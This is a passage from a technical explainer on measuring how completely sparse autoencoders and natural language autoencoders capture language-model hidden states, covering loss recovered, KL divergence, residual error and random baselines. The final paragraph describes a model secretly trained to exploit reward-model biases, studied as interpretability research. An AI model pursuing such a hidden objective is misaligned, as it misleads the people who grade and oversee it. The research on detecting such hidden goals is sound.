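| 27 | 12.45 | 26.11 | 3.08 |

If Gemma gave all of its roughly 256,000 tokens the same probability, its loss would be about 12.45 nats. Zeroing the stream after layer 27, the last one, produces exactly this loss. Zeroing it at layer 13 produces a much higher loss, because the later layers then give high probability to wrong tokens. A reconstruction at layer 13 could therefore be useless and still score well above zero.

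The table also shows why scores from different parts of a model aren't comparable. At layer 13, a 0.04-nat increase in loss corresponds to 99.9% loss recovered in the residual stream but only about 12% at the MLP's output. When an experimenter zeroes one MLP, the rest of the residual stream still gets through, so there is little loss to recover. For this reason, Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest the raw increase in loss may be more informative. They add that the choice of measure doesn't matter when comparing SAEs at the same place in the same model, since each baseline only shifts and rescales the score.

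### How much is 0.4 nats?

The raw increase is comparable across layers, but it doesn't tell us whether the damage is large. Gao and colleagues propose asking how much training compute it would take to build a model that is as good as the damaged one. The answer comes from a scaling law, a formula for how a model's loss falls as its training compute grows. Take this invented one:

$$L(C) = 1.7 + a\,C^{-0.05}$$

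Here $C$ is the compute, $a$ is a constant, and 1.7 nats is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes because text is partly unpredictable. The original model in the example is 1.3 nats above this floor and the spliced model is 1.7 above it. Solving for the compute gives

$$\frac{C_{\text{spliced}}}{C_{\text{original}}} = \left(\frac{3.0 - 1.7}{3.4 - 1.7}\right)^{1/0.05} = \left(\frac{1.3}{1.7}\right)^{20} \approx 0.005$$

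So a decoding that recovers 95% of the loss against zeros leaves a model equivalent to one trained on about 0.5% of the compute.

In 2024, Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's hidden state five-sixths of the way through the network with the reconstruction from their largest sparse autoencoder (SAE), which had 16 million features. On 64-token passages, loss recovered was 98.2%, measured against replacing the hidden state with zeros. But the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Most other SAEs of the time probably did worse, and informal estimates put typical ones at 1% to 10% of pretraining compute, or lower.

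The compute figure is so much worse because the last few tenths of a nat of improvement take the most compute. Under the invented law, a rise in loss from 4.5 to 4.9 nats leaves about 7% of the compute, while a rise from 2.0 to 2.4 leaves less than a ten-millionth. An increase of 0.4 nats is therefore much more serious in a strong model than in a weak one.

However, the figure depends heavily on the scaling law. In the original example, changing the exponent from 0.05 to 0.1 raises the figure from 0.5% to about 7%. Keeping the exponent at 0.05 and raising the irreducible loss to 2.0 lowers it to about 0.1%. Researchers need a precise law fitted to the model they are studying, and they often don't have one. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open language models, could not convert its results for Gemma 2 9B because it had no access to that model's loss curves. The conversion also doesn't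 make different places in a model comparable, since splicing in an MLP's output will usually correspond to a smaller loss of compute than splicing in the whole stream.

Sometimes an existing family of models can replace the scaling law. Delisle and Tan measured Pythia models of several sizes, all trained on the same data. Pythia-6.9B had a loss of 2.97 nats, which rose to 3.20 with an SAE spliced into one layer. Pythia-1.4B had a loss of 3.19 without an SAE. By this comparison, the splice reduces the larger model's performance to that of a model trained with about a fifth of the compute. With a zero baseline of 11 nats, which is realistic for this family, the same splice would recover 97% of the loss. Replacing Pythia-6.9B with Pythia-70M, which is about a hundredth of its size, would score 80% on the same scale.

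A large model with a damaged layer and a small undamaged model can have the same average loss while failing on different texts. Compute is a good way to convey the size of the damage, but a figure of 10% doesn't mean that the SAE has captured 10% of the state, because compute measures how hard the lost performance was to gain in training.

### Cross-entropy or KL divergence?

The loss in the splice test is the cross-entropy on the text that actually follows. One can also compare the model's two outputs with each other, using the KL divergence. If $p$ is the original model's prediction and $q$ is the spliced model's, the two measures of damage are

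$$\Delta L = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{text}}\left[\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\ln\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]$$

Both average the same quantity, but the first takes the next token $y$ from real text and the second takes it from the original model's own predictions. If the model predicted text perfectly, the two would be equal.

Suppose that in some context the next word is "rabbit" half the time and "habit" half the time. The original model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%, and the spliced model gives them 20% and 80%. Both models have a cross-entropy of 0.92 nats, so the loss doesn't increase even though the reconstruction has swapped the two probabilities. The swap does show up in the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is 0.83 nats.

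The main argument for using KL to judge how completely a decoding captures a state is that it measures how far the new output is from the one the state originally caused. KL is also never negative, whereas a damaged model can have a lower cross-entropy than the original. Rajamanoharan and colleagues obtained scores above 100% at the attention output of Gemma-7B's last layer. Their text differed from Gemma's training data, and the model did better on it when they replaced that attention output with its mean. A decoding could therefore score above 100% there by discarding information.

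The argument for cross-entropy is that it measures how well the model predicts the data, while KL measures how closely the output matches the original model's. KL therefore penalises a decoding for failing to reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and it counts a change as a loss even when accuracy is unaffected. Cross-entropy is also the only one of the two that can be converted into training compute. It is the natural choice for measuring how much performance is lost by running the model on decoded states.

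In practice the two often move together. When Gao and colleagues kept the number of active features fixed and varied only the dictionary size, both measures followed a clean power law in the reconstruction's squared error. The relationship did not always hold when they changed the number of active features after training.

### A good vector with bad predictions

Squared error does not always track either measure. In the made-up two-entry state from the first section, one decoding explained 99% of the variance but recovered none of the loss, while another explained 1% and recovered all of it.

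The conflict is worse when the decoding has to be short. Suppose the two entries instead follow independent bell curves around zero, with variances of 99 and 1. As before, the later layers ignore the first entry, and the sign of the second determines whether the next word is "rabbit" or "mouse". By Shannon's formula, the best code for squared error uses all of its first 3.3 bits (½ log₂ 99) on the first entry. At that point it explains 98% of the variance but carries no information about which word comes next. A single bit for the sign of the second entry explains only 0.6% of the variance but restores every prediction. Training an SAE on squared error pushes it towards the first kind of code.

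Real models show milder versions of this. Delisle and Tan measured the damage from their SAEs in nats, which one can set beside the fraction of variance explained (FVE) from the previous section:

| Model | FVE | Added loss |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 0.115 nats |
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 0.081 nats |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 0.089 nats |
| Gemma-2-2B | 95.3% | 0.089 nats |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 0.080 nats |

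The damage was greatest where FVE was highest and smallest where FVE was lowest. Storing the dominant direction of the states separately reduced the added loss by 44% in the Qwen model and by 3% to 8% in the other four models.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) gives a more extreme case from Pythia-70M. At layer 3, an ordinary SAE left a residual about 34% as long as the state, recovered 94.7% of the loss, and increased the loss by about 0.5 nats. At layer 5, an SAE with a more compact decoder left a residual of the same relative length, but it recovered only 3.6% and increased the loss by about 5.1 nats. An ordinary SAE at layer 5 did worse, scoring −55%. Layer 5 is the model's last, so its output goes almost directly to the unembedding, and Mendoza-Smith suggests that such states are hard to rebuild without breaking this final step.

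Conversely, a decoding can have a large reconstruction error and still preserve most of the model's performance. At layer 12 of Qwen2.5-3B, an SAE recovered 98.3% of the loss although its residual was about half as long as the state. Other kinds of error of the same size might do more harm.

### Replacing several layers at once

Following a computation through a model requires decodings at several layers. *ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) found that the SAEs that reconstruct the vectors best do not always work best together.

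Much of a later state is carried over from earlier layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. SAEs trained separately at each layer therefore learn the same content repeatedly. Poduval and colleagues first fit a linear map, with an added constant, that predicts the state at one selected layer from the state at the previous one. The SAE at the later layer then learns only what the map misses:

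$$r_{m+1} = h_{m+1} - (A_m h_m + c_m)$$

A ReSAE rebuilds $h_{m+1}$ by applying the map to the rebuilt earlier state and adding the SAE's reconstruction of $r_{m+1}$.

One experiment on Pythia-1.4B replaced the states at four layers with reconstructions that used 40 to 320 active features per layer. Ordinary SAEs explained 82.3% to 90.2% of the variance, depending on the number of features, and ReSAEs explained less at every setting, from 78.0% to 86.4%.

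In one version of the test, each SAE receives the state from a run of the unmodified model. ReSAEs had lower prediction loss than ordinary SAEs at every setting in this version, reaching 2.398 nats with 320 active features, compared with 2.260 for the unmodified model. In the harder, online version, each SAE receives the state produced by the replacements below it, so errors can build up. Ordinary SAEs did better online with few active features, but ReSAEs did better with 160 and 320.

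The gap was larger in Gemma-2-9B, where Poduval and colleagues replaced four to seven layers with 160 active features each. Online, ReSAEs added 0.743 to 1.093 nats and ordinary SAEs added 1.591 to 2.371, depending on how the layers were spaced. With undamaged inputs, ReSAEs added 0.026 to 0.058 nats.

Poduval and colleagues conclude that their method uses less capacity on content that the model merely passes along and more on what the next layers compute with. That is plausible, but some of the improvement may also come from a longer code. Each replacement overwrites the whole stream, so with undamaged inputs only the last one should affect the output. A ReSAE rebuilds that last state from the active features of all the selected layers, through the chain of maps, while an ordinary SAE uses only the features of its own layer. However, the ReSAEs had the same longer code when explained variance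 was measured and still explained less of it, so the two scores still disagree.

The experiment also shows that the joint damage from decoding several layers isn't the sum of the single-layer damages. Poduval and colleagues subtract that sum from the joint damage. If the damage is 0.3 nats for each of two layers alone and 0.4 for both together, the difference is −0.2. The difference was strongly negative for ordinary SAEs, especially those with few active features, perhaps because several layers were losing the same information. It was much closer to zero for ReSAEs with at least 80 active features. Single-layer scores therefore don't show how a model would perform with all of its layers decoded.

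However, ordinary SAEs usually did better than ReSAEs when Poduval and colleagues tried to remove a misleading attribute from Pythia's states without harming the rest.

### Running the model on the labels

All of these tests put back a vector built from exact feature strengths, but a person reads a short text label for each feature. The labels could all be wrong without changing the splice score, because the tests never use them.

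EleutherAI tested how well a model performs when its hidden state is rebuilt from text labels for the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A language model reads a feature's label and a passage, and estimates how strongly the feature is active at the last token. The SAE's decoder turns these estimates into a state, which the experimenters splice into the original model. If the labels captured everything about the features, the model would perform about as well as it does with the SAE's own reconstruction. In preliminary experiments, replacing the encoder entirely with these estimates almost completely destroyed the model's performance.

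To find out why, EleutherAI split the task into parts, using an SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 11 of Gemma 2 9B. About 50 features are active on a typical token.

The first part is to recognise which features are active. Given the features' labels, Llama 3.1 8B recognised 42% of the active features, and the 70B version 44%. Telling the 8B model how well each label had scored in an earlier test raised its figure to 58%. Missing half of the active features need not ruin performance, provided the strongest are kept. With only the strongest 20% and their true strengths, the KL divergence from the original model was of the same order of magnitude as with the full SAE. When EleutherAI selected features at random instead, it had to keep most of them. When the simulation missed some of the strongest features, the KL divergence could exceed 10 nats.

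The language model correctly identified 90% of the inactive features, but it still marked about 13,000 of them as active per token, when only 50 features were active. EleutherAI estimates that the model would need to identify 99.9% to 99.99% of the inactive features correctly, which would reduce these false alarms to roughly 130 to 13 per token.

The last part is to estimate how strong the active features are. Estimates on a scale from 0 to 9 correlated at only 0.16 to 0.21 with the true strengths. A label such as "words about rabbits" may describe when a feature is active but not how strongly it is active in a given sentence.

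The detailed tests used the model with the SAE already in place as their baseline, so any damage from the labels is in addition to the damage from the dictionary. As with probes, some of the failure is due to the reader, here Llama 3.1. It is an old model, and a stronger one might get more out of the same labels. Even so, the experiment shows that labels can preserve a model's predictions much less well than the dictionary they describe.

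### What an average can hide

A splice score averages over tokens, most of which are routine in ordinary text, so it can hide large errors on rare tokens. Suppose a model behaves unusually on one token in 10,000, and the decoding omits the information behind that behavior, adding 10 nats of loss on those tokens. The average loss rises by only 0.001 nats. If deleting the state entirely would raise the average loss by 8 nats, loss recovered falls by about 0.01 percentage points.

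The test text may also contain very few such cases. Delisle and Tan's figures come from about 18,000 predictions per model, so a behaviour this rare would occur about twice. Mendoza-Smith used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, enough for about a dozen occurrences. Assessing a particular behaviour would require running the test on text that triggers it and reporting that score separately.

Later layers can also recover information that a reconstruction has lost. In the couplet about the carrot, the state at the line break held the planned word "rabbit". If a reconstruction loses this plan but preserves the words "grab it" at the earlier positions, layers above the splice could work out a rhyme again. The model's loss might then barely change, and the decoding would score highly despite missing the plan. The score could also stay high if the model stores the same information twice and the decoding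 keeps only one copy.

Loss recovered may also be high because the later layers don't use the missing information on the text being tested. A state can hold information that would matter only if a question about it came later in the passage. High loss recovered therefore shows that the reconstruction is enough for these predictions, which is weaker than showing that it contains everything the model could use.

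A low score is also ambiguous. A reconstruction can keep nearly all of the information but be unlike any state the later layers have received, so they respond badly to it. This may be one reason some reconstructions do worse than a vector of zeros, which contains no information.

A stricter test would look for the worst case instead of the average. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) does this for a different kind of decoding, which splits a small language model's weights into many simple parts. Only a few parts should be needed on any given input, so removing the others, wholly or partly, should barely change the output. During training, the method searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage to the output, and adjusts the parts until even those removals do little. For hidden states, a similar search could look for passages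 on which a reconstruction changes the output most. If even those changes were small, that would be much stronger evidence that the decoding is complete than a high average score.

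## What is in the part that a dictionary leaves unexplained?

The released sparse autoencoders (SAEs) compared earlier left 11% to 37% of the variance unexplained. Anyone who claims that such a decoding is nearly complete needs to know what the unexplained part contains.

The unexplained part could be noise, which here can only mean variation that the later layers don't use, because a language model normally computes its states deterministically. In that case, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) underestimates how complete the decoding is. The unexplained part could also consist of features that the dictionary was too small to include. Those are real omissions, but a larger dictionary would fix them.

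Some of the state's structure may also be impossible to express as a sum of a few directions. In that case, a larger dictionary may not help, and this method can't list the missing content. *Projecting Assumptions* (2025) argues that every SAE has built-in assumptions about how concepts are arranged, and that these determine what it can extract and what it may miss entirely.

An SAE can also represent features it has learned inaccurately, for example by giving an active feature the wrong strength. These errors end up in the residual too, even though the decoding includes the feature.

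### The part that a linear map can predict

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to separate these possibilities. They fitted a matrix $B$ (and a constant, omitted here) that predicts the residual from the original state:

$$h - \hat h = B h + n$$

They call $Bh$ the linear error and the remainder $n$ the nonlinear error.

Suppose a state is the sum of three perpendicular features and the dictionary contains only two of them. The residual is the third feature, and a matrix that projects the state onto that feature's direction predicts the residual perfectly. Now suppose the dictionary contains a feature whose strength is 0, 0.5 or 2 equally often, but the encoder outputs 0 for strengths below 1. The residual is 0.5 when the strength is 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and the best linear prediction explains only 8% of its variance. So missing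 features tend to produce linear error, while the encoder's mistakes tend to produce nonlinear error. This division isn't exact, because real features overlap and a linear map can't fully separate them.

Engels and colleagues tested released SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the matrices on 150,000 states and evaluated them on 97,000 others, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each passage, which are easier to rebuild. The linear error made up 15% to 72% of the residual's variance, depending on the SAE. For one SAE in the middle of Gemma 2 9B, with about 16,000 features and 60 active per token, the two parts were about equal.

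The reconstructions were about 10% shorter than the states, but this alone does not explain the matrix's predictions. If the matrix only corrected for length, its predictions would point in the same direction as the state, with a cosine similarity near 1. The actual similarity was about 0.5.

The size of the residual is even easier to predict than its direction. In most layers, a linear probe on the state explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the residual's squared length, though it did worse in the first and last few layers.

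### Larger dictionaries shrink only one part

In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active features had less linear error, but the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant. As a hypothetical example, a small dictionary might leave 30% of the variance unexplained, split evenly between linear and nonlinear error. A larger one might leave 24%, with the nonlinear error still at 15% of the variance and the linear error down to 9%. The same pattern held for individual tokens, and small and large SAEs mostly reconstructed the same tokens badly. In some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the dictionary grew, but there were few SAEs to compare. Allowing more active features also reduced the nonlinear error.

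Engels and colleagues extended these trends to larger dictionaries. The curve for the total error levelled off above the nonlinear part, so some linear error would remain at any size. They propose that the residual has three ingredients:

$$h - \hat h = \text{absent features} + \text{dense part} + \text{introduced error}$$

The part due to absent features shrinks. The dense part, which is anything in the state that isn't a sparse sum of directions, accounts for the linear error that persists. The introduced error comes from the SAE's own mistakes and makes up most of the nonlinear error.

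*Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) supports the first item. Its SAEs for Gemma 2 9B were trained only on clinical text, which leaves more of the dictionary for clinical features. They had a smaller residual than general-purpose SAEs, and a larger share of that residual was nonlinear. One would expect both results if specialising moved absent features into the dictionary.

A dictionary's error can shrink without the dictionary gaining new content. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) found that larger SAEs may learn narrower features that combine concepts smaller SAEs already had. For example, a dictionary with features for "red" and "square" might add one for "red square". It can then represent a red square with one active feature instead of two, which frees the other for something else.

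### How different is the nonlinear part?

If the nonlinear error consisted of ordinary features, its squared length should be easy to predict with a linear probe. For example, if feature A has strength 3 when it is active and a perpendicular feature B has strength 4, the squared length is always 0, 9, 16 or 25. A linear probe can get these values exactly by multiplying the first strength by 3 and the second by 4, then adding the results. Engels and colleagues found that linear probes predicted the squared length of whole states almost perfectly, but did notably worse on the nonlinear error than on the linear error.

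They also trained new SAEs on each part of the residual. The SAE for the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable in an automated test. These differences are small, and an SAE does badly on the linear error too, so the result is weak evidence that the two parts differ in kind.

The nonlinear part of the error affects the model's predictions. Engels and colleagues added the linear and nonlinear parts back to the reconstruction one at a time and ran the remaining layers of Gemma 2 9B. Each part reversed a share of the increase in loss caused by the reconstruction, roughly in proportion to the part's size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part.

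The SAE's encoder chooses the active features in a single step. Engels and colleagues instead searched for the best combination separately for each state, using a method called gradient pursuit and keeping the dictionary and the number of active features the same. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. If the nonlinear error does come from the SAE's mistakes, choosing the features in one step isn't the main cause.

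Decodings of earlier parts of the model were slightly more useful. Linear regressions from the SAE outputs for the preceding state, attention layer or MLP explained 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and 6% to 10% of the total error, so these outputs contain a small part of what the dictionary misses.

To check the proposed ingredients, Engels and colleagues built artificial states from an SAE's own reconstructions, whose features they all knew. They hid some features from the dictionary and added noise to either the state or the reconstruction. Their estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the noise added to the state, and their estimate of the introduced error had a correlation of 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstruction. But the method failed on artificial states made from 100,000 random directions. It therefore works if real features are arranged like the ones that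 SAEs learn, and whether they are is part of what is in question.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still treats the origin of the error floor as unresolved. It argues that curved structure isn't enough to explain a floor, because more features can approximate a curve more closely. For example, if a model arranges the hours of the day in a circle and the SAE can use only one active feature for the position, eight evenly spaced directions leave 5% of the variance unexplained, and 80 leave 0.05%. The paper also warns that percentages of "dark matter" aren't comparable across studies, because some studies measure unexplained variance, while others count weighted paths through a model or prompts that someone has judged.

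### Do SAE errors do more harm than random ones?

In 2024, Wes Gurnee compared SAE reconstructions in GPT-2 small with random vectors at the same distance from the original state. The reconstructions raised the KL divergence and the loss about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, whereas both should do equal damage if the residual were like random noise. The gap appeared at every layer and remained when he replaced the state at only one token. He called the errors pathological because the SAE seemed to lose the information that the model's predictions depend on.

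The result depends on how the random error is chosen. An error vector with no preferred direction is spread evenly over all 768 dimensions, while real states vary much more along some directions than others. If the later layers respond mainly to the directions in which states normally vary, most of the random error has little effect.

An earlier follow-up by Heimersheim and Mendel moved each state towards another realistic vector instead. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, point out a flaw in this comparison. Halfway to the other vector, half of the original state is gone, so the comparison deletes content as well as adding an error. They therefore used the difference between two other vectors as the direction of the error:

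$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the size of the error. In one version, $x_1$ and $x_2$ are real states from other texts. In the other, they are random vectors with the same average and the same correlations between entries as real states.

Lee and Heimersheim confirmed on about 2 million tokens that SAE reconstructions do much more damage than errors in completely random directions. The damage was generally similar to that from either of the new baselines. The match was close at layer 6 for SAEs with various numbers of active features, but it varied considerably between layers. These results support Gurnee's measurement but mostly undermine his interpretation, at least for this one small model. SAE errors seem about as harmful as swapping in a random piece of another state, so the residual still isn't harmless.

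The harm also depends on how the SAE was trained. Lee and Heimersheim tested end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output instead of the hidden state. These SAEs leave large residuals, yet when the researchers moved the state along the error, the KL divergence stayed low up to a distance of about 50, then rose sharply. For comparison, two states at this layer are about 82 apart on average. An end-to-end SAE can have a large residual because it leaves out variation that hardly affects the next token.

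### Looking for named properties in the residual

The most direct way to test whether the residual contains a property is to train a probe on the residual. But even if the probe succeeds, the decoding may also contain the property. Suppose a feature for plural subjects has strength 10 or 0, and the SAE rebuilds it as 9 or 0. The residual along that direction is then 1 or 0, so a probe can read the property perfectly from either the residual or the reconstruction.

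Conditional probing is the fair test. It measures how much the prediction improves when a reader of the decoding also receives the residual. In the example, the improvement is zero. A probe on the residual alone can also fail to detect information that the decoding omits, for example if the property is whether two signs agree and the residual contains only one of them.

Studies that compare probes with single SAE features only partly answer the question. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studies a network that analyses signals from a particle detector. A linear probe on the network's full 256-entry state predicted errors in the estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925 (0.5 is guessing), but no single SAE feature passed the paper's tests for this property. The information could equally well be in the residual or spread over several features.

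In *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, Deshpande (2026) trains probes on the original states and on the reconstructions, then compares their predictions. He proves that two decodings with the same squared error and the same number of active features can preserve different properties. In his simplest example, the states are (1, 0) and (0, 1). One decoding changes the first state to (1.5, 0), and the other changes the second to (0, 1.5). Both have the same total squared error, but each distorts a different probe.

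The deeper reason is that squared error and readability weight directions differently. Leaving out a direction with variance $s$ adds $s$ to the squared error. If all possible properties count equally, it costs a linear probe

$$\left(\frac{s}{s+\lambda}\right)^2$$

where $\lambda$ penalises large weights in the probe. With $\lambda = 0.01$, directions with variances of 100 and 1 cost 1.00 and 0.98. Losing the second does almost as much harm to the probes, although it adds only a hundredth as much squared error.

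Deshpande then added a term to the training objective that rewards reconstructions for preserving the probes' predictions. In three pairs of runs on GPT-2 small, this reduced the distortion of those predictions by 10.6% to 11.4%, and the reconstruction error was also very slightly lower. About two-thirds of random test properties clearly benefited, but ordinary training preserved some properties better in every group of tokens. His properties are mostly arbitrary patterns of numbers rather than named concepts. The new SAEs also did worse on a standard test of GPT-2's ability to work out which person a sentence refers to, and a matched pair of SAEs for Pythia showed no gain when probes could use only a few features to recognise concepts. The experiments show that SAEs with residuals of equal size can omit different things, but they don't identify what any particular SAE omits.

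### Rebuilding the vector from the wrong features

Researchers don't know the true features of a language model, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial states from features they chose. Each state had 100 entries and was a sum of about 20 features from a set of 3,200 random directions. They gave the SAEs the right dictionary size and the right number of active features, then checked how closely each true direction matched the nearest direction in the dictionary.

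When all features were equally common, three of the four SAE types explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active features instead of fixing it for each state, had a close match (cosine similarity above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 features. The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features.

In a more realistic version, the rarest features occurred in about three of every million states and the most common in about six of every hundred. All four types of dictionary now explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the others recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common. Dictionaries that left about the same amount of variance unexplained therefore recovered very different shares of the features.

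The low shares are less striking if one weights features by how often they occur. With these frequencies, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, and the most common 43% for nearly 99%. This weighting suits a user who cares about typical tokens, but not one looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

The features in this experiment occurred independently, but real features don't. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) offers a larger test with 16,384 known features, some arranged in hierarchies. It reports explained variance separately from feature recovery and matches each dictionary direction to a different true feature, so one direction can't count twice. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes another score for whether a learned feature is active on the same inputs as its match, which it may not be even if it points in the right direction.

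For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues used SAEs with random parts as a baseline. They froze either the dictionary directions or the encoder at random values and trained the rest. In a milder version, the directions could move, but their cosine similarity with their random starting points had to stay at or above 0.8. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features per token:

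| SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy from one feature | Causal editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85.2% | 72.1% | 0.720 |
| Directions near random start | 78.5% | 65.9% | 0.728 |
| Random directions | 57.0% | 69.2% | 0.554 |
| Random encoder | 47.5% | 63.8% | 0.641 |

The editing score measures whether changing the features for "Paris" can alter the model's answer about which country Paris is in without altering its answers about other facts. Automated interpretability scores were also close, at 0.90 for the trained SAE and 0.88 for the version that stayed near its random start.

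Trained SAEs explained significantly more variance than these baselines in all 30 of the paper's comparisons, so Korznikov and colleagues overstate the result when they write in their introduction that the baselines also "match" trained SAEs on this measure. Trained SAEs did significantly better in only 21 comparisons for probing and 20 for editing. The milder baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 to any direction perpendicular to that point, so it can align strongly with a real feature. But Korznikov and colleagues also tried a limit of 0.95, which allows only 0.31, and the baseline still explained 69.1% of the variance.

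These results suggest measuring FVE from the score of a random dictionary rather than from zero. A dictionary of random directions explains 57.0% of the variance, which leaves 43.0 points to gain. The trained SAE gains 28.2 of them, or about 66%. An FVE of 85% correctly describes the reconstruction, but it overstates how much of the score depends on having learned the right directions.

A language model with random weights is another useful control. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained SAEs on randomized Pythia models and often found reconstruction and interpretability scores similar to those for trained models. Good scores therefore don't show that the features reflect anything the model learned.

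A dictionary can keep changing after the residual has stopped shrinking. *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* trained SAEs from different random starts on a small transformer that does modular arithmetic. The reconstruction loss levelled off within 20 epochs (passes through the data), but the dictionaries kept becoming more alike for over 1,000 epochs. Their average similarity eventually reached 0.73, which is 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries.

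### What can a residual of 15% be missing?

A dictionary can leave variance unexplained without losing any information. Suppose an SAE finds every feature but shrinks each state's distance from the mean to 61% of its true value. It leaves 0.39² ≈ 15% of the variance unexplained, yet a reader could recover each state exactly by multiplying the reconstruction's distance from the mean by 1/0.61 ≈ 1.64.

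The figure does limit what can be missing. Suppose a yes-or-no property holds on a fraction $p$ of tokens, and the average states with and without it are a distance $\delta$ apart. If the reconstruction contained no information about this property, the residual would have to contain at least

$$p(1-p)\,\delta^2$$

of the variance. Let the total variance be 100, so that the residual has 15. A property that holds on half of all tokens and shifts the state by 10 accounts for 25. That is more than the whole residual, so the reconstruction must contain at least some information about it.

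A property that shifts the state just as far but holds on one token in 10,000 accounts for only 0.01. The residual could contain 1,500 independent properties like this, and we can't tell from the average error whether it contains any. But on the tokens where such a property holds, losing it adds about 100 to the squared error, nearly seven times the average residual. The omission could therefore show up in the errors for individual tokens, if the test text includes some where the property holds.

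## How much of a state can be rebuilt from a description in plain language?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) rebuilds the hidden state from a text description, so its fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how much of the state's variance is recovered from that text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds the state from a dictionary of learned features, and its reconstruction doesn't depend on the text labels that people read.

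### From a vector to a paragraph and back

An NLA consists of two language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The **verbalizer** writes a text description of a state. Its prompt contains a placeholder token and an instruction to describe a vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replace the placeholder's embedding with the state, scaled to a fixed length.

The **reconstructor** turns the description back into a state. It has only the layers up to the one the state came from. It takes the description as input inside a short fixed prompt, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) converts its own state at the last token into the reconstruction $\hat h$.

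Training has two stages:

1. **Warm start.** A plain copy of the model has never received a state from a middle layer as an embedding, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut texts off at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. They trained the verbalizer to write Claude's answer when given the state at the cut, and the reconstructor to produce that state when given the answer.
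2. **Reinforcement learning.** The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each state, and the reconstructor turns each one into a vector. If three descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the third less likely. The reconstructor meanwhile takes an ordinary training step towards the true states. This stage needs no summaries from Claude.

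Because the squared error doesn't require readable text, some early runs without the warm start drifted into garbled text while FVE went up. Besides the warm start, a penalty on the KL divergence keeps the text readable. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, describe it as a penalty for moving away from the warm-started verbalizer. With $z$ for the description, training maximizes

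$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\text{verbalizer} \,\|\, \text{warm-started verbalizer})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the warm-started verbalizer would write a certain word with probability 1/1,000, and the trained one writes it half the time. That word alone adds about 3.1 nats to the penalty (½ ln 500), so a strange code word has to reduce the error a lot to be worthwhile. The penalty favours text that resembles Claude's summaries, whether or not it is true.

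### What does an FVE of 0.7 cover?

The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning raised this to 0.6 to 0.8 for the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. FVE grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the training adds about the same amount. Raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on two machines with eight H100 processors each, or 576 processor-hours.

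These scores are high for such short descriptions. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.75 with descriptions of at most 150 tokens. That is above the ceiling of 0.63 calculated earlier for an unstructured state of that size, so the descriptions must depend on structure in the states.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every state to length one before they compute the error, so the score ignores the state's length, as it did for the SAEs of Gao and colleagues. If the reconstruction also has length one, FVE measures angles, because the squared error is $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. Suppose the mean of the scaled states has a squared length of 0.5. The variance is then 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and an FVE of 0.70 leaves an error of 0.15, which corresponds to an angle of about 22°. If the mean were zero, the variance would be 1, and the same FVE would correspond to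 an angle of about 32°.

The score also covers only one layer, which for the three main Claude NLAs was two-thirds of the way through the model, and other layers can hold different information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 secretly trained to exploit known biases in a reward model, the system that grades a model's answers during training. An NLA just before the network's midpoint produced descriptions that mentioned reward models, while those from NLAs at the two-thirds point mentioned some of the specific biases but not reward models.

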